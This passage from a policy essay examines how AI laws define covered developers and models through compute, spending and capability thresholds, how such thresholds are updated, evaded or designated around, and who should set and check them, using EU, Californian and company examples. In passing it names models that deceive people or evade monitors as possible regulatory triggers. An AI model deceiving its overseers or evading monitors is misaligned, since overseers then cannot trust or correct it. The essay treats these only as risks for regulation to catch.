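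Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet training it almost certainly took far fewer operations than the bill's threshold of 10^26. A law that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered o1-mini without anyone having to count those operations.

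Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen when AI does the research. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a better design, and its developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold. A legislature could give the new model the old one's status, but it would then have to decide what happens if people contributed half of the ideas, or if the new model designs a third model. A law that covers the company avoids these questions. It can also impose duties that are not tied to a particular model, such as guarding research secrets and watching for staff who might sabotage safety systems.

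They considered writing the dangerous property itself into the law, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. They rejected this for now because experts disagree about what such properties look like, and an important purpose of regulation is to find out. A rule that applies only once the danger is clear can't help much with that.

The expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI recommended against generic developer-level thresholds in its 2025 report. Headcount, for example, is a poor guide to what a company can build, since a young AI company with a small staff can produce models as capable as those of the largest technology firms. This objection is strong against counting employees or total revenue, but much weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to count spending on AI. SB 53 uses revenue for its strictest duties, so a laboratory with $3 billion from investors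 and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and avoid those duties, whereas a spending test would cover it.

A spending threshold also stays useful for longer than one based on the compute of a single training run. A company that learns to train a model with a third of the compute will probably put the savings into experiments, synthetic data and more reinforcement learning, so its total spending need not fall. Managers know their budgets in advance and auditors already examine their accounts. A company could still divide its research among subsidiaries, so a good definition would add up spending across the whole corporate group. It could also record research as something else, and firms near the threshold would have the same reason to stay below it as French employers with 49 workers.

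The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it misses smaller companies that catch up later. Suppose a leading company spends $900 million to train a model with a dangerous ability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, another company can build an equivalent two years later for about $100 million, and a law that starts at $500 million will not apply to it. Someone who obtains the original model's weights can spend even less. Ball and Ramakrishnan aim mainly at new and uncertain risks, which the biggest spenders will usually meet first, but a developer's size is a poor guide to risks that are well known and cheap to reproduce.

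### Any of, or all of

Each measure misses different cases, so a rule can combine several. Which developers the rule covers then depends heavily on whether they must meet at least one test or all of them. Two invented developers, tested against three cut-offs, illustrate the difference. Alder is a small laboratory with an unusually efficient and capable model. Birch is a big company that has spent heavily on a mediocre one.

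| | Cut-off | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^26 operations | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Best model's index score | 170 | 178 | 150 |
| Yearly spending on AI | $1 billion | $200 million | $3 billion |
| Rule: any of the three | | Covered | Covered |
| Rule: all three | | Exempt | Exempt |
| Rule: at least two | | Exempt | Covered |

The compromise in the last row produces the worst outcome because it covers the weaker model and exempts the stronger one. Compute and spending both depend largely on money, so tests based on them tend to fail in the same cases, and their agreement should not override a test that doesn't share this fault.

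Suppose three tests each miss 20 per cent of dangerous developers and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. An "any of" rule misses 0.8 per cent of the dangerous developers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) but flags about 27 per cent of the harmless ones. An "all of" rule flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless developers but misses about 49 per cent of the dangerous ones. Real mistakes overlap, as Alder and Birch show, so an "any of" rule would miss more than 0.8 per cent.

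An "all of" rule is also easier to escape than an "any of" rule, because a developer only has to get below the easiest cut-off rather than all of them. Nvidia did this with the first American chip controls by slowing only the connections between its chips.

The same choice affects the argument about loss. Pachocki's limits would rest on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5 and o3 counts mainly against a limit based on loss alone. If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89 or an index score of 145, whichever came first, the loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and the index limit would have stopped o3. If the agreement had required both, neither model would have been stopped. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding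 up AI research.

An "any of" rule is easy to justify when it triggers a report or a round of tests, but harder when it triggers a ban on release, because Birch would then have to hold back a harmless product. Regulators could reduce this problem by using each measure when it becomes available. Spending is known at the start of the year and could determine who must report, planned compute or forecast loss could determine when testing begins, and the test results could determine which safeguards a model needs.

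Such a sequence can accidentally become an "all of" rule. If only developers that spend heavily have to report, and only those that report have to run tests, Alder's model never gets the capability test, even though it would exceed the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the compute line for large developers to 10^25. That proposal has the same limitation, because Alder's model exceeds the lower line but Alder may be too small for the law to apply. The sequence needs a separate way to cover capable models from small developers, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below the compute line.

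## Rules for updating a threshold, proving a case and choosing who decides

People who agree that a compute line is out of date can still disagree about which way to move it. Suppose a legislature set its line at 10^25 operations three years ago. To keep covering models at the same level of capability, it has to lower the line as training becomes more efficient:

line after t years = original line ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^t

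To keep covering only a small number of very large models, it has to raise the line as those models grow:

line after t years = original line × (yearly growth of the largest training runs)^t

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, estimates that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, after three years the falling line reaches 3.7 × 10^23 and the rising line reaches 9.1 × 10^26, about 2,500 times higher. A compromise at their geometric mean would be 1.8 × 10^25, close to the original number. Leaving the line unchanged can therefore look moderate even though it serves neither purpose.

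Erben and colleagues add that society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once dangerous, for example by using AI for defence. This is a reason to lower a capability threshold more slowly, or even raise it. But a fixed threshold is safe only if defences improve as quickly as training methods do.

Erben and colleagues preferred to raise the threshold over time. They would use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can examine only so many, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so brings in many old models. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations. Their advice assumed that compute was still growing faster than efficiency, and Kaplan's disclosure about Claude has since weakened it. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed some of the most advanced models of 2026, which they wanted to catch. It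 would also be lenient when judged by capability. After three years in which efficiency tripled annually, 10^26 operations achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 at the start, more than fifty times the compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023.

A rule for updating a threshold needs to state the purpose the new number must serve. An official told only to keep the threshold "up to date" could defend either raising or lowering it.

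### Four ways to move a line

Indexing works well when a published statistic suits the threshold's purpose, as with merger thresholds tied to national income. Nobody publishes an official figure for algorithmic efficiency, and researchers' estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to sixtyfold. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could pay for experiments that remove one improvement at a time from a training method, to measure how much compute each one saves. Such experiments are very expensive at the scale of the leading models and could not cover methods that companies keep secret.

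A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run adjusts automatically, but it gives the company behind that run some control over it. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A company that then announces a run of 2 × 10^27 raises the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and exempts every model between the old and new thresholds, including its own smaller ones. A threshold based on the trend across many leading models would be harder for one company to shift.

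Scheduled reviews give companies more warning. Erben and colleagues propose two a year, and a standing expert body that could call another if something unexpected happened. At the growth rate they assume, the largest training runs would roughly double in size in six months, so reviewers would have to set the threshold for the end of that period, not the day of the review. Companies could also time their training, which typically takes two to six months, around a review date they knew in advance.

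A review changes nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it, and that person may act slowly. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates from American agencies that a new rule takes between six months and more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration averages 3.5 years. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 47 in that time. Congress can shorten the process, for instance by letting an agency take comments after a rule has come into force.

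Congress can also adopt an outside standard, including its future versions, in a statute, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. An agency's regulation has to name a particular version, so a federal regulator that wanted to use the latest edition of a capability index would probably need Congress to provide for that by statute.

### The European line stays at 10^25

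The EU gave its regulator the power to update the threshold, which most American AI laws do not give their regulators. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art". It does this by delegated act, a change it can make without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object.

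The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if its purpose is to track capability. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford large training runs, which is a reason to raise the threshold if its purpose is to keep the list short. The phrase "state of the art" favours the second purpose, as does the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But where the most advanced models use less compute than their predecessors, even that purpose does not support a higher threshold.

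France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. LexisNexis reports that the internal note of February 2026, which made a review of the threshold a priority for that year, also gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's online text of the Act, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still set the threshold at 10^25 in late November.

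Almost three years after negotiators agreed on the number, a power designed for amending it quickly had produced no amendments. The delay probably did more good than harm, because raising the line to 10^26 in 2025 would have taken some of the leading models of 2026 out of the presumption. It also shows that a power to update does not guarantee an update, especially when governments want the number changed for reasons that the law does not mention. One such reason is relief for local firms, which may be a sensible aim but is unrelated to the state of the art.

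California has its Department of Technology review the definitions but leaves the power to change them with the legislature. The department must deliver the first of its yearly recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the terms under review, which include "large frontier developer", so the department can question the revenue threshold as well as the compute threshold. If the department recommends a compute threshold in January, the legislature adopts it by autumn and it takes effect the next January, a threefold efficiency gain over that year will have made it three times too high for a law that aims at a constant level of capability.

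Legislators have a reason to keep the power to update a threshold for themselves. An agency might use a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots, or regulate a hundred times as many models. In comments for the Institute for Law & AI titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) propose procedural rules to deal with this. The law would state the threshold's purpose, list the evidence the agency must consider, set a timetable for reviews, assign updates to a body with enough expertise and money, and give companies notice and a chance to respond.

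Their sample purpose clause would limit updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. This would prevent an agency from extending the threshold to ordinary chatbots. But because the clause joins the two purposes with "or", the agency could justify moving the threshold up or down. A tighter clause would have one purpose for each duty and could also limit how far a single update may move the threshold, perhaps to a factor of ten.

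In the United States, such a clause would protect the agency as well as restrain it. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power, and that courts expect clear authorisation on questions of great economic or political importance. An agency that relies on unclear wording has even less protection since *Loper Bright*.

### Who has to prove what

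In the EU, the compute line does not finally settle which models pose systemic risk. It settles who has to make the case. For a model above the line, the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out these steps:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and so classifies it as posing systemic risk.
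3. With its notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception because its particular characteristics keep it from posing such risks.
4. If the provider does not prove this, the Commission rejects the argument and the classification stands.

Below the line, the Commission has to make the case:

1. It opens an assessment on its own initiative, or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.
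2. It compares the model with the criteria in an annex to the Act. Autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive, according to a European Commission FAQ.
3. If it finds capabilities or an impact equal to those of models with high-impact capabilities, it designates the model.
4. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months.

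This arrangement gives borderline cases a default. A doubtful model above the line is covered, and a doubtful model below it is exempt until the Commission acts. A legislature can choose a default by comparing the two possible mistakes. It should cover a doubtful model if:

chance it is dangerous × harm of missing it > chance it is harmless × cost of covering it

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as burdening a harmless one, it is better to cover any model with more than a one-in-21 chance (about 5 per cent) of being dangerous. Nobody can measure those quantities precisely, but the inequality shows why a presumption can be fair even when most models above the line are harmless. Heavier duties need a higher chance of danger to justify them.

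Article 52 is less helpful for old models. It grants the right to a reassessment only to providers of designated models, and mentions the argument for an exception only as part of the notification. It is therefore unclear how a provider should ask for release when its model was above the threshold and world-leading but has since been overtaken. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exemptions for models that have fallen out of use, or that have been on the market for months without materially adding to a particular risk. Such exemptions would also answer much of the objection to lowering a compute threshold, since a regulator could release the old models that the lower threshold brought in. A model that can still help someone build a weapon should not qualify merely because it is old.

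The power to designate is also limited in practice because the Commission has to notice a model first. Since August 2026 it has had strong powers, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says include requests for information, access to models for testing, and fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

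Two other studies for the Commission's research service could make designation depend less on case-by-case argument. *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models* combines the results of many benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose that providers above a certain size report how many people their models reach. Measuring reach would help identify a risk that capability tests miss, because a single fault in a mediocre model with 500 million users can do widespread damage.

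Even the compute figure needs proof. Erben and colleagues want providers to calculate it twice, once from the chips they used and once from the model's parameters and training data. The two results normally differ by a factor of two at most, so a larger gap would justify questions. The researchers also propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This check would flag an honest and efficient developer, as DeepSeek appears to have been in 2024, as well as a dishonest one, but a regulator should want to know about both.

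### A line before the line

A warning line sits below the real one and triggers only a notice, some extra tests or a plan. How far below depends on how long the regulator or company needs to prepare:

warning line = real line ÷ (yearly growth)^(years needed to prepare)

If a developer's training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and a regulator needs six months, the warning line for a threshold of 10^25 should be at about 4.7 × 10^24.

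The EU achieves a similar effect by requiring a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's reasoning that developers can know this early because they plan their training and allocate compute in advance. Erben and colleagues think that a developer typically becomes certain only one to three weeks before the main training run. The developer also has little to report about a model that does not yet exist. They therefore propose one notice when the developer commits the compute, another after training and a third when the model is finished.

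Warning lines are more valuable for capability thresholds, where the evidence is less exact. Anthropic's policy, for example, could have set a warning line at 1.5 times the earlier pace of progress, below its threshold of double. Even the company's lowest estimate in April 2026, 1.86 times, would have crossed that line, provided that gains counted regardless of their cause. Counting all gains produces more false alarms, but a false alarm here would have required the company only to do some extra testing and write a report.

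The warning line will also have borderline cases, and companies may design around it. Nvidia's H20 chip, for example, scored just below the level at which exporters had to notify the US government. Officials who want early warning should probably make the duties it triggers light enough that companies gain little by avoiding them.

### Splitting the work to stay below

Some developers may try to stay below the threshold on paper, for example by selling two smaller models behind a single interface. An anti-avoidance clause lets the decider apply the law as if an arrangement made to escape a duty did not exist. Under such a clause in the American merger rules, officials ignore any device that companies use to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal.

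The clause creates uncertainty because it depends on motive. A developer who trims a planned run to just under the threshold may be saving money, avoiding the law, or both. If the clause covered that decision, developers just below the threshold couldn't know whether the law applied to them until an official had judged their reasons, and much of the advantage of using a number would disappear.

The clause should therefore cover only arrangements that change how the compute appears in the records, such as dividing one project among subsidiaries. It should not cover a smaller training run, which really does use less compute. If the resulting model is dangerous anyway, a power to designate it is the better remedy, because designation depends on the model and not the developer's intent. A drafter can reduce uncertainty by listing examples, offering rulings in advance and keeping the penalties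 civil. The Analogue Act shows the risk of attaching prison sentences to a catch-all standard. It reaches drugs that no list names, but experts are left arguing about similarity.

Erben and colleagues propose a more predictable defence, which is to count all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters unless the rules expressly exclude it. A new training technique that contributes in this way would count as soon as it was invented, and anyone using it would have to argue for an exclusion. No one would need to prove a motive. But they also warn that every definition of training compute encourages developers to find designs that satisfy it while defeating its purpose, so the rules would still need frequent revision.

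Arnold and Bernardo recommend considering exemptions for small businesses, some start-ups and developers of open-source models, partly because exemptions can settle a political argument that would otherwise be about the threshold itself. This may be worthwhile, but each exemption gives companies another way to avoid the rule, by arranging their business to qualify. The suggestion to make the open-source exemption revisable is a sensible precaution.

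### Companies, regulators and outside evaluators

In autumn 2024, researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the research organisation GovAI asked experts who should set AI thresholds and who should check whether a system has crossed one (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They scored answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Task | Who should do it | Average score |
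|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others | 1.08 |
| Set the threshold | Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Set the threshold | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Set the threshold | Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Set the threshold | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Check for a crossing | Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
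| Check for a crossing | State bodies | 0.89 |
| Check for a crossing | AI companies | 0.79 |
| Check for a crossing | Third-party auditors, accredited or not | 0.46 |

The experts firmly opposed letting companies alone choose a threshold but were fairly comfortable with companies measuring themselves against it. That distinction makes sense because a company has the best information about its own models, and a regulator can check a measurement more easily than it can undo a self-serving choice of what to measure. The experts were also more worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) than about almost anything else in the survey.

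The results reflect opinion and do not show which arrangement works. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part, and fewer than 130 answered these questions. Many belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and only about a fifth worked in the private sector. Private-sector respondents gave much less support to telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. They scored the idea at 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

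A regulator can demand evidence and impose penalties, which no outside evaluator can do on its own. But it may lack staff, and the French and German governments' pressure on the Commission shows that public officials have conflicts of interest too. An outside evaluator can specialise and work faster. METR reviewed Anthropic's research threshold and reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company did, but Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence readers could see. An evaluator that depends on a company for access or fees has a reason not to offend it. Accreditation helps only if somebody else can withdraw it and the evaluator has a legal right to the evidence.

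### The panel that was to recognise AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried using an expert panel to determine when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), one of the vaguest terms in the field. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The timing mattered because Microsoft's investment gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, and some of those rights were to end when OpenAI reached AGI.

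*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the two companies' attempts to define AGI. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold was numerical but not closely related to the meaning of AGI. A very popular but limited product might earn $100 billion, while a system that outperformed people at most work might earn less because of competition.

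In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply.

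In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. According to OpenAI (2026), the revenue payments now continue to 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to models and products until 2032. The announcement does not mention the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

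The panel apparently never had to decide anything, so its end is no evidence that experts could not have recognised AGI. But the companies had asked it to apply a vague term when a fortune depended on its decision, and they eventually preferred dates and a cap. Safety rules can use dates for reviews and reports, but not for the safeguards themselves, because a dangerous capability may appear before the set date. A public panel would need a published test, members whom neither side could choose alone, and a deadline for its decisions.

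### How the designs compare

The table rates these designs against the four kinds of drift. Some ratings are based on a single case, and others on the wording of a rule that nobody has tried yet.

| Design | Stretching | Proxy drift | Gerrymandering | Redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number in a statute | Strong: a model's total is above 10^26 or it is not | Weak: most Claude models of 2026 were below 10^26 | Weak: French firms stop at 49 workers | Fairly strong: raising the US bank threshold took a vote in Congress |
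| Number indexed to a statistic | Strong: the number is still exact | Good for mergers, but AI has no agreed index of efficiency | Weak: companies bought more competitors in deals just under the merger threshold | Strong: a formula sets the merger threshold each year |
| Line tied to the largest training run | Strong once everyone knows the largest run | Weak: it rises while the compute needed for a capability falls | Doubtful: one company's announcement could move it | Untried |
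| Regulator's power to change the number | Little effect | Unproven: the EU has not moved its line | Good: new US limits covered Nvidia's A800 within a year | Weak: US officials also used their power to ease chip controls |
| Presumption with a power to designate | Fairly good: above the line, the provider must resolve the doubt | Good on paper: the Commission can designate an efficient model | Good on paper: staying below 10^25 does not guarantee exemption | Little effect: the Commission can still amend the criteria |
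| Warning line | Good: every estimate from April 2026 would have passed a line at 1.5 | Little effect unless it moves too | Weak: Nvidia's H20 scored 2,368 against a line of 2,400 | Weak: Anthropic turned a binding threshold into a checkpoint in 2024 |
| Anti-avoidance or similarity clause | Weak: each newly listed drug is a new point of comparison | No effect on honest gains in efficiency | Good: prosecutors can reach unlisted drugs | No effect |
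| Company sets and judges its own threshold | Weak: since July 2026, doubtful models count as below Anthropic's line | Mixed: a company can correct its policy quickly, but need not | Weak: Anthropic eased a security standard eight days before activating it | Weak: Anthropic's policy had nine versions in under three years |
| Outside evaluator checks the company | Fairly good: METR found a crossing plausible after Anthropic had reported "not yet" | Can report it but not correct it | Limited: Anthropic redacted much of the evidence | Can criticise a change but not prevent it |
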